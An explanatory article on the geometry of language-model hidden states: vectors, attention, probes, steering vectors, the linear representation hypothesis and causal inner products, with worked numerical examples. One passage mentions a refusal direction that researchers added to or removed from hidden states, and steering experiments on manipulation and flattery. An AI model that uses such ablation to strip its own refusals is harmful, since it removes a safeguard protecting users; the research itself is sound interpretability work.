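# How language models represent concepts as points and directions in high-dimensional space

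## What are the points and directions, and where in the model are they?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. Internally, the program works with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Just as three numbers specify a point in ordinary space, 4,096 numbers specify a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The model turns each text it processes into a set of such points, and many concepts, such as the tense of a verb or the sentiment of a sentence, seem to correspond to directions in which the points can shift.

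Unlike a language model, a symbolic store such as a database or knowledge graph keeps each fact as an explicit record, for instance "France, capital, Paris". A program retrieves "Paris" by supplying the exact key "France, capital", and if the key contains a typing error, it gets nothing. The entries are arbitrary labels, so "France" is no closer to "Italy" than to "seven" unless some other record connects them. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that memorization and table look-up cannot account for all of language models' behaviour, although some critics hold that these models are little more than look-up tables with an element of chance. Yetman argues that part of the behaviour depends on representations, meaning internal states that carry information about something and play a causal role in what the system does.

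### Vectors and how to compare them

Suppose a model worked in only three dimensions and its state at some moment was h = (2, 1, 0). These numbers describe both a point and the arrow to it from the origin, (0, 0, 0). "Direction" means which way the arrow points, whatever its length.

By Pythagoras's theorem, the length of a three-coordinate vector h is ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + h₃²). For h = (2, 1, 0), this is √5, or about 2.24. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃. For h and the vector (1, 1, 0), it is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of dot products.

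The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as on how closely their directions match. The cosine removes the effect of length: cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For h and (1, 1, 0) it is about 0.95.

Projection measures how far one vector extends along the direction of another. It equals a · b / ‖b‖, which is about 2.12 in the same example. A subspace is a line, a plane or a flat region of more dimensions that passes through the origin. It contains every vector that one can build by scaling and adding a few chosen vectors. A plane, for example, consists of all the sums c₁u + c₂v. The same formulas apply to vectors with thousands of coordinates, but the sums have more terms.

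### One prompt from tokens to scores

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Before the model runs, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A typical tokenizer would split the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one for each word.

The model has a table, the embedding, with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It copies out the five rows as the first hidden states, one at each position in the text. The model must also encode word order. GPT-2, a model from 2019, adds a learned vector for each position to the row at that position, while the LLaMA models rotate certain vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*).

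The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the states at this position and all earlier ones by another matrix to get "keys". It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by a constant to get a score, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then multiplies the states by further learned matrices, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the hidden state at the current position. A head at the last word, "is", might put most of its weight on "France"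 and so add information about France to the state at "is".

The second part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that the model applies separately at each position. It typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the hidden state with its own input vector, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the function's output, to the hidden state. An MLP therefore responds to some directions in the space and moves the hidden state along others.

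Both parts add to the hidden state without replacing it. After any layer,

hidden state = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized the name "residual stream" for this running sum. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions for the components of a standard transformer.

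*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers. For the five-token prompt, Gaperon would produce 5 × 33 = 165 hidden states, counting the embeddings, and each is a point in the same 4,096-dimensional space.

Modern models normalize the hidden state before each part of a layer processes it, rescaling it to a standard length and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned constant. Ferrando and colleagues note that the rescaling places the states on the surface of a sphere. The state's direction therefore affects what that part computes far more than its length does. Length still matters indirectly, because adding the same vector changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one.

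After the last layer, the model uses only the hidden state at the final position to predict the next token, since no other position has access to the whole prompt. A second table, the unembedding, holds an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of the final state with each output vector gives that token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

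probability of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary.

The program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The unembedding does not undo the embedding, despite its name. Elhage and colleagues show this with a transformer that has no layers, so the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. The best this model can do is predict each token from the one before it. If "Obama" often follows "Barack", the input vector of "Barack" has to give a high score to "Obama", not to "Barack". The unembedding can also give scores before the last layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, multiplies hidden states from any layer by the unembedding to list the tokens that score highest at that stage.

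### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the final hidden state for the prompt is h = (2, 1, 0) and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with the output vectors Paris (1, 1, 0), Rome (1, −1, 0) and seven (0, 0, 1). Without normalizing h, its dot products with these vectors give scores of 3 for Paris, 1 for Rome and 0 for seven. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

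The output vectors of Paris and Rome differ only in the second coordinate, so the direction (0, 1, 0) separates the two cities in this small space. In the table below, the state moves along that direction in the second and third rows, and along the first axis in the last row.

| Hidden state | Scores (Paris, Rome, seven) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
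| (2, −1, 0) | 1, 3, 0 | 0.11, 0.84, 0.04 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |

A shift of two units along the separating direction swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" and leaves the probability of "seven" unchanged. A shift along the first axis makes both cities more probable relative to "seven", while "Paris" remains about 7.4 times as probable as "Rome". In this example, the separating direction represents which city it is, and the first axis distinguishes cities from numbers.

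Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the same vector from every output vector leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting (1, 0, 0) from all three, for example, turns Paris into (0, 1, 0), Rome into (0, −1, 0) and seven into (−1, 0, 1). The scores for h = (2, 1, 0) each drop by 2, to 1, −1 and −2, so their differences stay the same, but the cosine between h and Paris falls from 0.95 to 0.45. A cosine between a hidden state and a single output vector therefore means little by itself, because a model with identical behaviour could have a different one. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) shifts all of a model's output vectors by a common amount before rounding them to a few bits, choosing the shift that keeps the rounded model's predictions closest to the original's.

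### The number of dimensions in current models

Hidden states in most open models have between about two thousand and seven thousand coordinates. The first five rows below come from the list of model configurations in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, and the last two come from DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens in vocabulary |
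|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,560 | 248,320 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 201,088 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3,072 | 200,064 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4,096 | 100,278 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5,120 | 202,048 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 128K |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 128K |

The number of dimensions grows much more slowly than the size of the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its tables and matrices), hundreds of times as many as Qwen3.5 4B, but its hidden states are less than three times as wide. The eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *From Associations to Activations* (2026) all have between 3,072 and 5,120 dimensions. Every model in the table has a vocabulary many times larger than its number of dimensions, so its output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

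Some of the largest recent models do not use a plain running sum. DeepSeek-V4 carries four vectors at each position where a standard transformer carries one. Each layer takes a weighted mixture of the four as its input, and the model remixes them from layer to layer. Kimi K3, which has 93 layers and 7,168 dimensions, uses "attention residuals". According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each of its layers takes a weighted mixture of up to nine stored vectors, including the original embedding and summaries of earlier groups of layers. Layers in these models still receive a single vector of the usual width, but it is no longer simply the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Results from GPT-2 or the early LLaMA models, which use the plain sum, may therefore not apply to them.

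### Fixed embeddings and changing hidden states

The model copies the same row of the embedding table whenever a token occurs, so the token's embedding is static. The later hidden states are contextual, which means they depend on the text that came before.

The word "bank" ends both "After a morning of fishing he sat down on the bank" and "She paid the cheque into the bank". Suppose it starts as the same three-dimensional vector, (3, 0, 0), in both sentences. These numbers are invented, and the second coordinate is positive for landscape and negative for finance. In the first layer, attention brings in information from "fishing" in one sentence and "cheque" in the other, and the MLP builds on it, giving the states (3, 1.5, 0) and (3, −1.5, 0). The second layer changes them to (3, 2, 1) and (3, −2, 1). The cosine between the two states falls from 1 to 0.6 after the first layer and to about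 0.43 after the second. Because both states started from the same embedding, the difference between them comes entirely from what the layers added.

Word order matters because attention in these models reaches only backwards. In "The bank of the river was steep", the hidden states at "bank" receive no information from "river", which comes later. Only the positions from "river" onwards can combine the two words, so a researcher who wants to find out which sense of "bank" the model represents has to look there.

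### Single coordinates and two-dimensional plots

Each coordinate had a meaning in the small examples only because the numbers were chosen that way. In the residual stream of a real model, single coordinates usually have none. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it, without changing the model's behaviour. If we turn the Paris example by 45 degrees in its first two coordinates, the hidden state becomes (0.71, 2.12, 0), Paris becomes (0, 1.41, 0) and Rome becomes (1.41, 0, 0), but the scores are still 3, 1 and 0. A rotation changes the coordinates but preserves lengths, dot products and cosines, so it makes little sense to ask what the 1,207th number in a hidden state stands for. Individual neurons inside an MLP are more likely to mean something because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain,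 the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which breaks the symmetry.

Papers often plot hidden states in two dimensions because nobody can see 4,096, and such plots distort distances. In the Paris example, plotting only the first two coordinates puts the states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) at the same point, even though the first gives Paris a probability of 0.84 and the second gives "seven" a probability of 0.87.

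Researchers use better methods than dropping coordinates, but each loses some information. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and plots the points along the first two. This treats large variation as important, so a concept that shifts the state only slightly may not appear in the plot. UMAP, a nonlinear method, is designed to keep neighbouring points together. It shows clusters well, but it does not preserve straight lines, and the result depends on settings the researcher chooses.

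A few unusual points can also make a plot hard to read. In GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-7B, Ning and colleagues found that the hidden states at the first position of a text are far longer vectors than the rest. When a plot includes them, the remaining points can shrink into a patch with no visible structure. One remedy they describe is to rescale every vector to the same length, but this discards any information in the lengths.

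## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction, and how is this tested?

In the Paris example, one direction separated the two cities because their output vectors differed in a single coordinate. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained language models also represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

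Researchers do not all mean the same thing by it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses:

- In the subspace sense, pairs of words that differ only in the concept are separated by vectors with a common direction.
- In the measurement sense, a linear formula applied to the hidden state gives the probability that the concept is present.
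- In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as the language of a word or the gender of the person it refers to. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Changing from English to French and changing from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot do both at once.

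### Word pairs that share an offset

The best-known evidence for the subspace sense is older than the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vectors in a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, roughly satisfied "king" − "queen" = "man" − "woman". Adding the offset from "man" to "woman" to the vector for "king" therefore gives a point near "queen".

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the output vectors are man (1, 0), woman (1, 2), king (4, 1) and queen (4, 3). The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2), the same as from "king" to "queen". The offset from "man" to "king" is (3, 1), the same as from "woman" to "queen". The first offset gives the direction for gender, and the second gives the direction for royalty.

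Researchers test this pattern with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" They compute b − a + c from the words' vectors and choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, had a reported accuracy of 75 percent on one collection of such questions. Its accuracy was below 30 percent on BATS, a larger collection that covers more kinds of relation. The offsets therefore predicted the right word for some relations but failed for many others.

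An analogy question is a demanding test because the right word has to rank above every other word in the vocabulary. Park and colleagues tested only whether the offsets for one concept point in a common direction. They used LLaMA-2 7B and 27 concepts: 22 from BATS, four pairs of languages, and the contrast between common and rare words. For each concept, they averaged the offsets of all word pairs except one and projected the remaining pair onto the average. They did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs aligned with the average far better than the random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Offsets can therefore share an approximate direction, but it may be too rough to pick out the fourth word of an analogy.

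### Probes that read a concept from the hidden state

A linear probe takes the dot product of the hidden state h with a vector w and adds a constant b. If the concept has two values, a function then turns w · h + b into a probability. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states for texts with known labels and adjust w and b until the predictions fit the labels.

At the last layer, the subspace sense already implies the measurement sense. The softmax's shared denominator cancels when we compare two words:

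log (probability of queen / probability of king) = h · queen − h · king = h · (queen − king).

The gender offset is therefore a probe. With the four words above and h = (0.5, 0.5), the scores are 0.5 for "man", 1.5 for "woman", 2.5 for "king" and 3.5 for "queen". Each female word scores 1 more than its male partner, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as that partner. Park and colleagues tested this prediction in LLaMA-2 using the French-to-Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone. It separated the hidden states for French Wikipedia passages from those for Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not.

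At earlier layers, researchers have to train the probe, and the result can depend on how they define the concept. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on game records to predict moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to read from its hidden states whether each square held a black or white stone. Lee and colleagues recount that these probes were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent at a middle layer.

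Both labellings describe the same board, but a black stone is "mine" before a black move and "yours" before a white one. If the model has a fixed direction for "mine", black stones lie at one end of it on one move and at the other end on the next, so no single linear formula can recover a stone's colour on every move. A researcher who tried only black and white could easily have concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board non-linearly.

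A probe can also output a number instead of a yes or no. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on LLaMA-2 and the Pythia family of open models to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. Latitude and longitude each has its own direction, so projecting a place name's hidden state onto both directions gives the place's position on a map. Lee and colleagues report that these probes' performance levelled off about halfway through the layers. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes similar work by Marks and Tegmark, who found a "truth direction" along which a linear probe separates true statements from false ones across a range of topics.

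### A direction as the difference of two means

The simplest way to compute a concept's direction is to average the hidden states from inputs with the concept, do the same for inputs without it, and subtract one average from the other. This requires no training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes a common version of this method, called contrastive activation addition, which uses questions with two opposing answers. In one question, the model must choose between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. Braun appends the impatient answer to one copy of the question and the patient answer to another, then records the hidden state at the answer token in each. He repeats this for many questions and averages the differences between the paired hidden states.

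With three questions and two-dimensional states, the calculation might look like this:

| Question | State with impatient answer | State with patient answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (5, 3) | (1, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |

The direction for impatience is (3, 0). We can use it as a probe by checking which side of the midpoint between the two means, (2.5, 2), a new state falls on along this direction. The state (3.5, 0) is on the impatient side because its difference from the midpoint, (1, −2), has a positive dot product with (3, 0). For steering, we add the same vector to a state. For example, (1, 1) becomes (4, 1), which lies among the impatient states.

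This method uses only the average of each group. A trained probe also uses how the states spread around those averages, so it may find a direction that separates the groups better. For example, if the groups form long, narrow clouds that lie side by side, slanted relative to the line between their centres, that line can be a poor guide to the boundary between them.

### Why a successful probe does not show that the model uses the concept

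A probe shows that a concept can be read from the hidden state. Lee and colleagues call this the formation of a representation and distinguish it from the representation's use, which means that later steps of the computation depend on it. For instance, the king and queen example could have a third coordinate that records whether the text is formal, with a zero there in all four output vectors. A probe could then read formality perfectly from the third coordinate, but setting that coordinate to zero in the hidden state would leave every score unchanged.

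A probe may also respond to something that accompanies the concept. If most of the French texts in a collection are about men, as Park and colleagues note, a probe for French can learn to respond partly to maleness. A more complex probe may even learn to solve the task itself from raw information in the hidden state. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to help show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity. A linear probe can also miss information that is there. White and colleagues, for example, recovered grammatical structure more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones.

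A direction can identify a concept accurately but rarely change the model's predictions as intended. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, computed directions for the groups to which animals and other organisms belong. In Llama 3.2 3B, these directions identified the correct group in 90 percent of test cases, and adding and subtracting them changed the model's prediction as intended in 65 percent. In the larger Qwen3 14B, they identified the correct group in 80 percent of cases but changed the prediction as intended in only 12 percent. These failures do not prove that the model ignores the information, since the added vector may have had the wrong length or the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

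### Adding a direction to change the output

Interventions directly test whether a model uses a direction. Braun reports that Nanda and colleagues changed which moves OthelloGPT predicted by adding and subtracting their directions for the stones. The model's choice of move therefore depends on the board state that the probes detect.

In a well-known case, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company released in 2024. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. When they strengthened the bridge direction in the hidden states, the model's answers shifted to the topic of the bridge.

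Adding one fixed vector takes little compute and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so researchers have tried it on many kinds of behaviour. It often works on average but still fails on many inputs. In a 2024 study summarized by Braun, Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, and for a considerable share of inputs the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. This was partly because the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the behaviour or the questions used to elicit it.

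Braun looked for signs that would predict these failures. He tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about subjects such as impatience and the willingness to manipulate people. For each set, he computed a vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 of 32, and measured how far it moved one answer's score relative to the other's on 500 other questions.

Steering was more reliable where the differences for single questions pointed the same way. The three differences in the table above have cosines of 0.95, 0.89 and 1 with their average, (3, 0). The differences (3, 6), (6, −8) and (0, 2) have the same average, but their cosines with it are only 0.45, 0.6 and 0. Both sets give the same steering vector, but none of the differences in the second set points closely along it. Braun also found that steering worked better where the states with and without the behaviour overlapped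 less along the steering direction.

He then computed vectors from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. So a vector that changes the output as intended may not be the only direction for the behaviour, or the best one.

Braun concludes that a single vector is often too simple an approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. His correlations are compatible with this view but do not rule out other causes he lists: the vector may overlap with the directions of other concepts, the strength needed may vary between inputs, or the direction may change with the context. Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced contrastive activation addition, also found that steering with large multiples of a vector made open-ended answers worse.

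### Why the angle between two concepts depends on a choice

The examples so far have used the ordinary dot product to measure angles and projections, but at the last layer, the model's probabilities do not determine that choice. If we divide the first coordinates of the four output vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" by 3, and multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by 3, every dot product between a hidden state and an output vector stays the same, and so does every probability. But the royalty offset changes from (3, 1) to (1, 1), and its cosine with the gender offset rises from 0.32 to 0.71.

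The same works for any invertible matrix A. If we multiply every output vector by A and every hidden state by the transposed inverse of A, the two changes cancel in the scores. Since the training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, Park and colleagues conclude that it cannot determine the angles between concepts. We therefore have to choose an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that generalizes the dot product and defines lengths and angles. In practice, the ordinary dot product still often gives sensible results. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* attributes this to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters in training, because it tends to make independent concepts almost perpendicular.

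Park and colleagues propose to choose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, and they call it a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

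⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where a and b are offsets between output vectors. Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The assumption does not lead to a single answer. In a space of d dimensions, d numbers remain free, and Park and colleagues set all of them to 1 for simplicity.

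For the four-word vocabulary, the covariance matrix has the rows (2.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25). Multiplying the gender offset (0, 2) by the inverse of this matrix gives (−0.67, 2). The dot product of the royalty offset (3, 1) with this vector is −2 + 2 = 0, so gender and royalty are perpendicular under the causal inner product, although their ordinary cosine is 0.32. "Whitening" the output vectors, which means multiplying them all by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), and then taking ordinary dot products gives the same result. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies this method to concepts in several languages and treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable.

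The calculation also yields a steering vector. The output words differ in gender by (0, 2), but adding a multiple of (0, 2) to the hidden state changes royalty as well. Adding a multiple of (−0.67, 2) changes only gender:

| Vector added to h = (0.5, 0.5) | Score of queen minus king | Score of king minus man |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (−0.33, 1) | 3 | 2 |

Park and colleagues tried the same kind of intervention on LLaMA-2 7B with the prompt "Long live the". Without steering, the most probable next word was "king". When they added their gender vector with a strength of 0.1, the most probable word became "Queen", and at 0.2 it became "queen". At 0.3, "king" was no longer among the five most probable words, which now included "lady", "woman" and "women". The vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the probability of "King" relative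 to "king", which differ only in capitalization.

### Objections to the causal inner product

Park and colleagues also computed the causal inner product for all pairs of their 27 concepts and found most of them nearly perpendicular. Golechha and Nandi objected in 2024 that random vectors would give a similar result. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical cosine is about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within one degree of a right angle. Golechha and colleagues also showed that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even without causal separability.

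A value near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts. Pairs that are not perpendicular are more informative, because random vectors would not produce a pattern among them. In LLaMA-2, the verb concepts were related to one another, and so were the four language pairs. Capitalization was related to three of the language pairs, but not to the pair French and Spanish, which have similar capitalization rules. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that stating the inner product explicitly turns a vague disagreement into a precise one about which inner product makes the concepts perpendicular.

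The theory also applies only to the last layer. Its proofs require the unembedding to multiply the hidden state directly, but a state at layer 10 still has to pass through many non-linear steps. Park and colleagues say they do not address the intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues point out, however, that experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle of the model. Probes and steering for sentiment and political perspective work best there, and in one 28-layer model they worked best at layer 15 for a set of behaviours that included refusal and flattery. Several of the clearest non-linear representations, meanwhile, come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

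### Categories and hierarchies

Concepts such as "animal" and the Golden Gate Bridge have no natural opposite, so their directions can't be computed from a pair like "king" and "queen". Park, Choe and Veitch, with Yibo Jiang, extended their theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represent "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length, whereas the gender concept had only a direction. They represent a category with several values as a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a tetrahedron, with one corner for each value.

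In this theory, the step from a general concept to a more specific one is perpendicular to the general concept's vector. For example, animal could be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0), bird (2, −1, 1) and fish (2, 0, −1). The last three vectors are the corners of a triangle. The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to (2, 0, 0), and so are the steps to bird and fish. Moving around the triangle changes the kind of animal but leaves the first coordinate at 2, so the state represents "animal" just as strongly. The four researchers tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

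The use of random vectors weakens this evidence as well. The step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to animal only if the dot product of the animal and mammal vectors equals the squared length of animal. If we replace animal with a random vector, the dot product is close to zero while the squared length is not, so the random vector is bound to fail. Lee and colleagues therefore regard the contrast between real and random parents as largely trivial.

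Sakata and colleagues tested hierarchies with a different method because they wanted to include the middle layers and names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth", which the earlier method could not handle. For each level of a hierarchy, they used a linear map to approximate the model's step from a child to its parent, such as from "Osaka" to "Japan". They inverted the map to get one direction for each parent. They kept only facts the models already answered correctly and tested the directions on branches they had not used to compute them. For places, they computed the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

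Across four Llama and Qwen models and five subject areas, the directions identified the correct parent in 53 to 98 percent of cases. The researchers then intervened by subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's, such as replacing "part of France" with "part of Germany" in the hidden state for "Paris". The prediction switched to the new parent in 12 to 75 percent of cases. For example, Llama 3.1 8B predicted that the baseball player Hank Aaron was a soccer player after an intervention, but it still predicted that LeBron James was a basketball player when they tried to change his sport to tennis. The information about hierarchies occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand. Each subject area had its own subspace, but the hierarchies had a similar structure in each.

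Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that polytopes define a category only by its members, not by the attributes they share. He suggests treating each attribute as a direction with a threshold, so that all states beyond the threshold have the attribute. "Bird" is then the region where "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" all hold. Adding "can hunt" gives "eagle", a smaller region inside "bird". Since real examples rarely separate perfectly, Xiong replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual ones. He reports support for the theory from five WordNet domains, but GPT-4o listed the attributes and decided which objects have them, so the test partly compares one language model with another.

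### Strong, weak and testable forms

In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished two forms of the hypothesis. The strong form is that models represent all the concepts they use as directions, and the weak form is that they represent some of them this way. A single exception refutes the strong form, and researchers have found several. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

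Lee and colleagues observe that the weak form, by contrast, cannot be refuted by a counterexample, because a defender can always reply that the concept was not one of the "some". Supporting examples do not establish a general result either, because evidence about one concept is of little use for judging another, and evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. Studies can also use the same label for different things. Park and colleagues used "gender" to mean the difference between words such as "king" and "queen", while Templeton and colleagues studied gender bias in sentences about nurses.

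Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it names a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. The evidence in this section supports each of these requirements. GloVe's accuracy depended on the dataset, OthelloGPT's on how the researchers defined the concept, and the results for sentiment on the layer. Their definition says that a concept is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

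average error of (Wh + b) over the dataset ≤ ε,

where h is the hidden state at the named layer and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. The definition treats use separately. The model uses the representation if changing it in a specified way changes the output as a real change in the concept would. A claim in this form can turn out to be false, but it also says nothing about any other model or concept.

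Yao and colleagues think even such a claim is incomplete. They see the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ on what kind of object a concept is and on which changes to the space change only how it is described. Suppose a steering vector v and a probe w are both (1, 1), and the hidden state is (2, 1), so the probe's reading is 3. If we double the first coordinate of every state and halve the second, the state becomes (4, 0.5). The steering vector is a difference between states, so it becomes (2, 0.5), but the probe has to become (0.5, 2) to keep the reading at 3. The cosine between v and w has fallen from 1 to 0.47, although the probe still gives the same reading and the steering vector still represents the same difference between states. Researchers who compare a probe with a steering vector by their cosine, or who add a probe's weights to the hidden state, are therefore choosing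 an inner product, often without saying so.

A single study can also use the same vector in two ways. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for refusal. They added it to hidden states, an operation that depends on the vector's length. In other tests, they removed each state's component along the vector, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, and they presented the results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that they concern different mathematical objects.

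They suggest stating which transformations of the space leave a claim intact. In mathematics, such a set of transformations is called a group, and its effect on the space is a group action. The more transformations a claim survives, the stronger it is:

| Transformations of the space | Examples of what they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift | The number of dimensions that a set of states spans |
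| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling | Angles and cosines between directions |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths, distances and the strength of a steering vector |

In a standard attention head, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its transposed inverse leaves every attention score unchanged. But it can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines are not a property of what the model computes. Some linear properties are more robust. *Beyond the Black Box* reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, such a property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

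Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, even if other versions could have produced the same outputs. But they say that anyone who wants to generalize from those angles should first check that they stay the same when the model is retrained from a different random start.

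## How can a few thousand dimensions hold so many concepts?

A space of 4,096 dimensions, such as the one Olmo 3 7B uses, has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that can write about chemistry, cricket and tax law in several languages seems to need far more concepts than that. They can fit if their directions are only nearly perpendicular, but then reading one concept picks up some noise from the others.

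### Exactly and nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose d vectors of length 1 in a d-dimensional space are all perpendicular to each other. Every vector in the space is then a sum of multiples of these d vectors, and its dot product with each of them gives the corresponding multiple. Another vector perpendicular to all of them would have zero for every multiple, so it would be the zero vector, which has no direction.

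In a plane, only two directions fit even if we allow cosines between −0.1 and 0.1 instead of requiring exactly 0. In thousands of dimensions, the same allowance makes room for vastly more directions. To see why, we can choose each coordinate of a d-dimensional vector by coin toss, as either +1/√d or −1/√d, which gives the vector a length of 1. The cosine of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be +1/d or −1/d. Most of the terms cancel. The sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √d × 1/d = 1/√d, which explains the typical cosine of 0.016 in LLaMA-2 7B.

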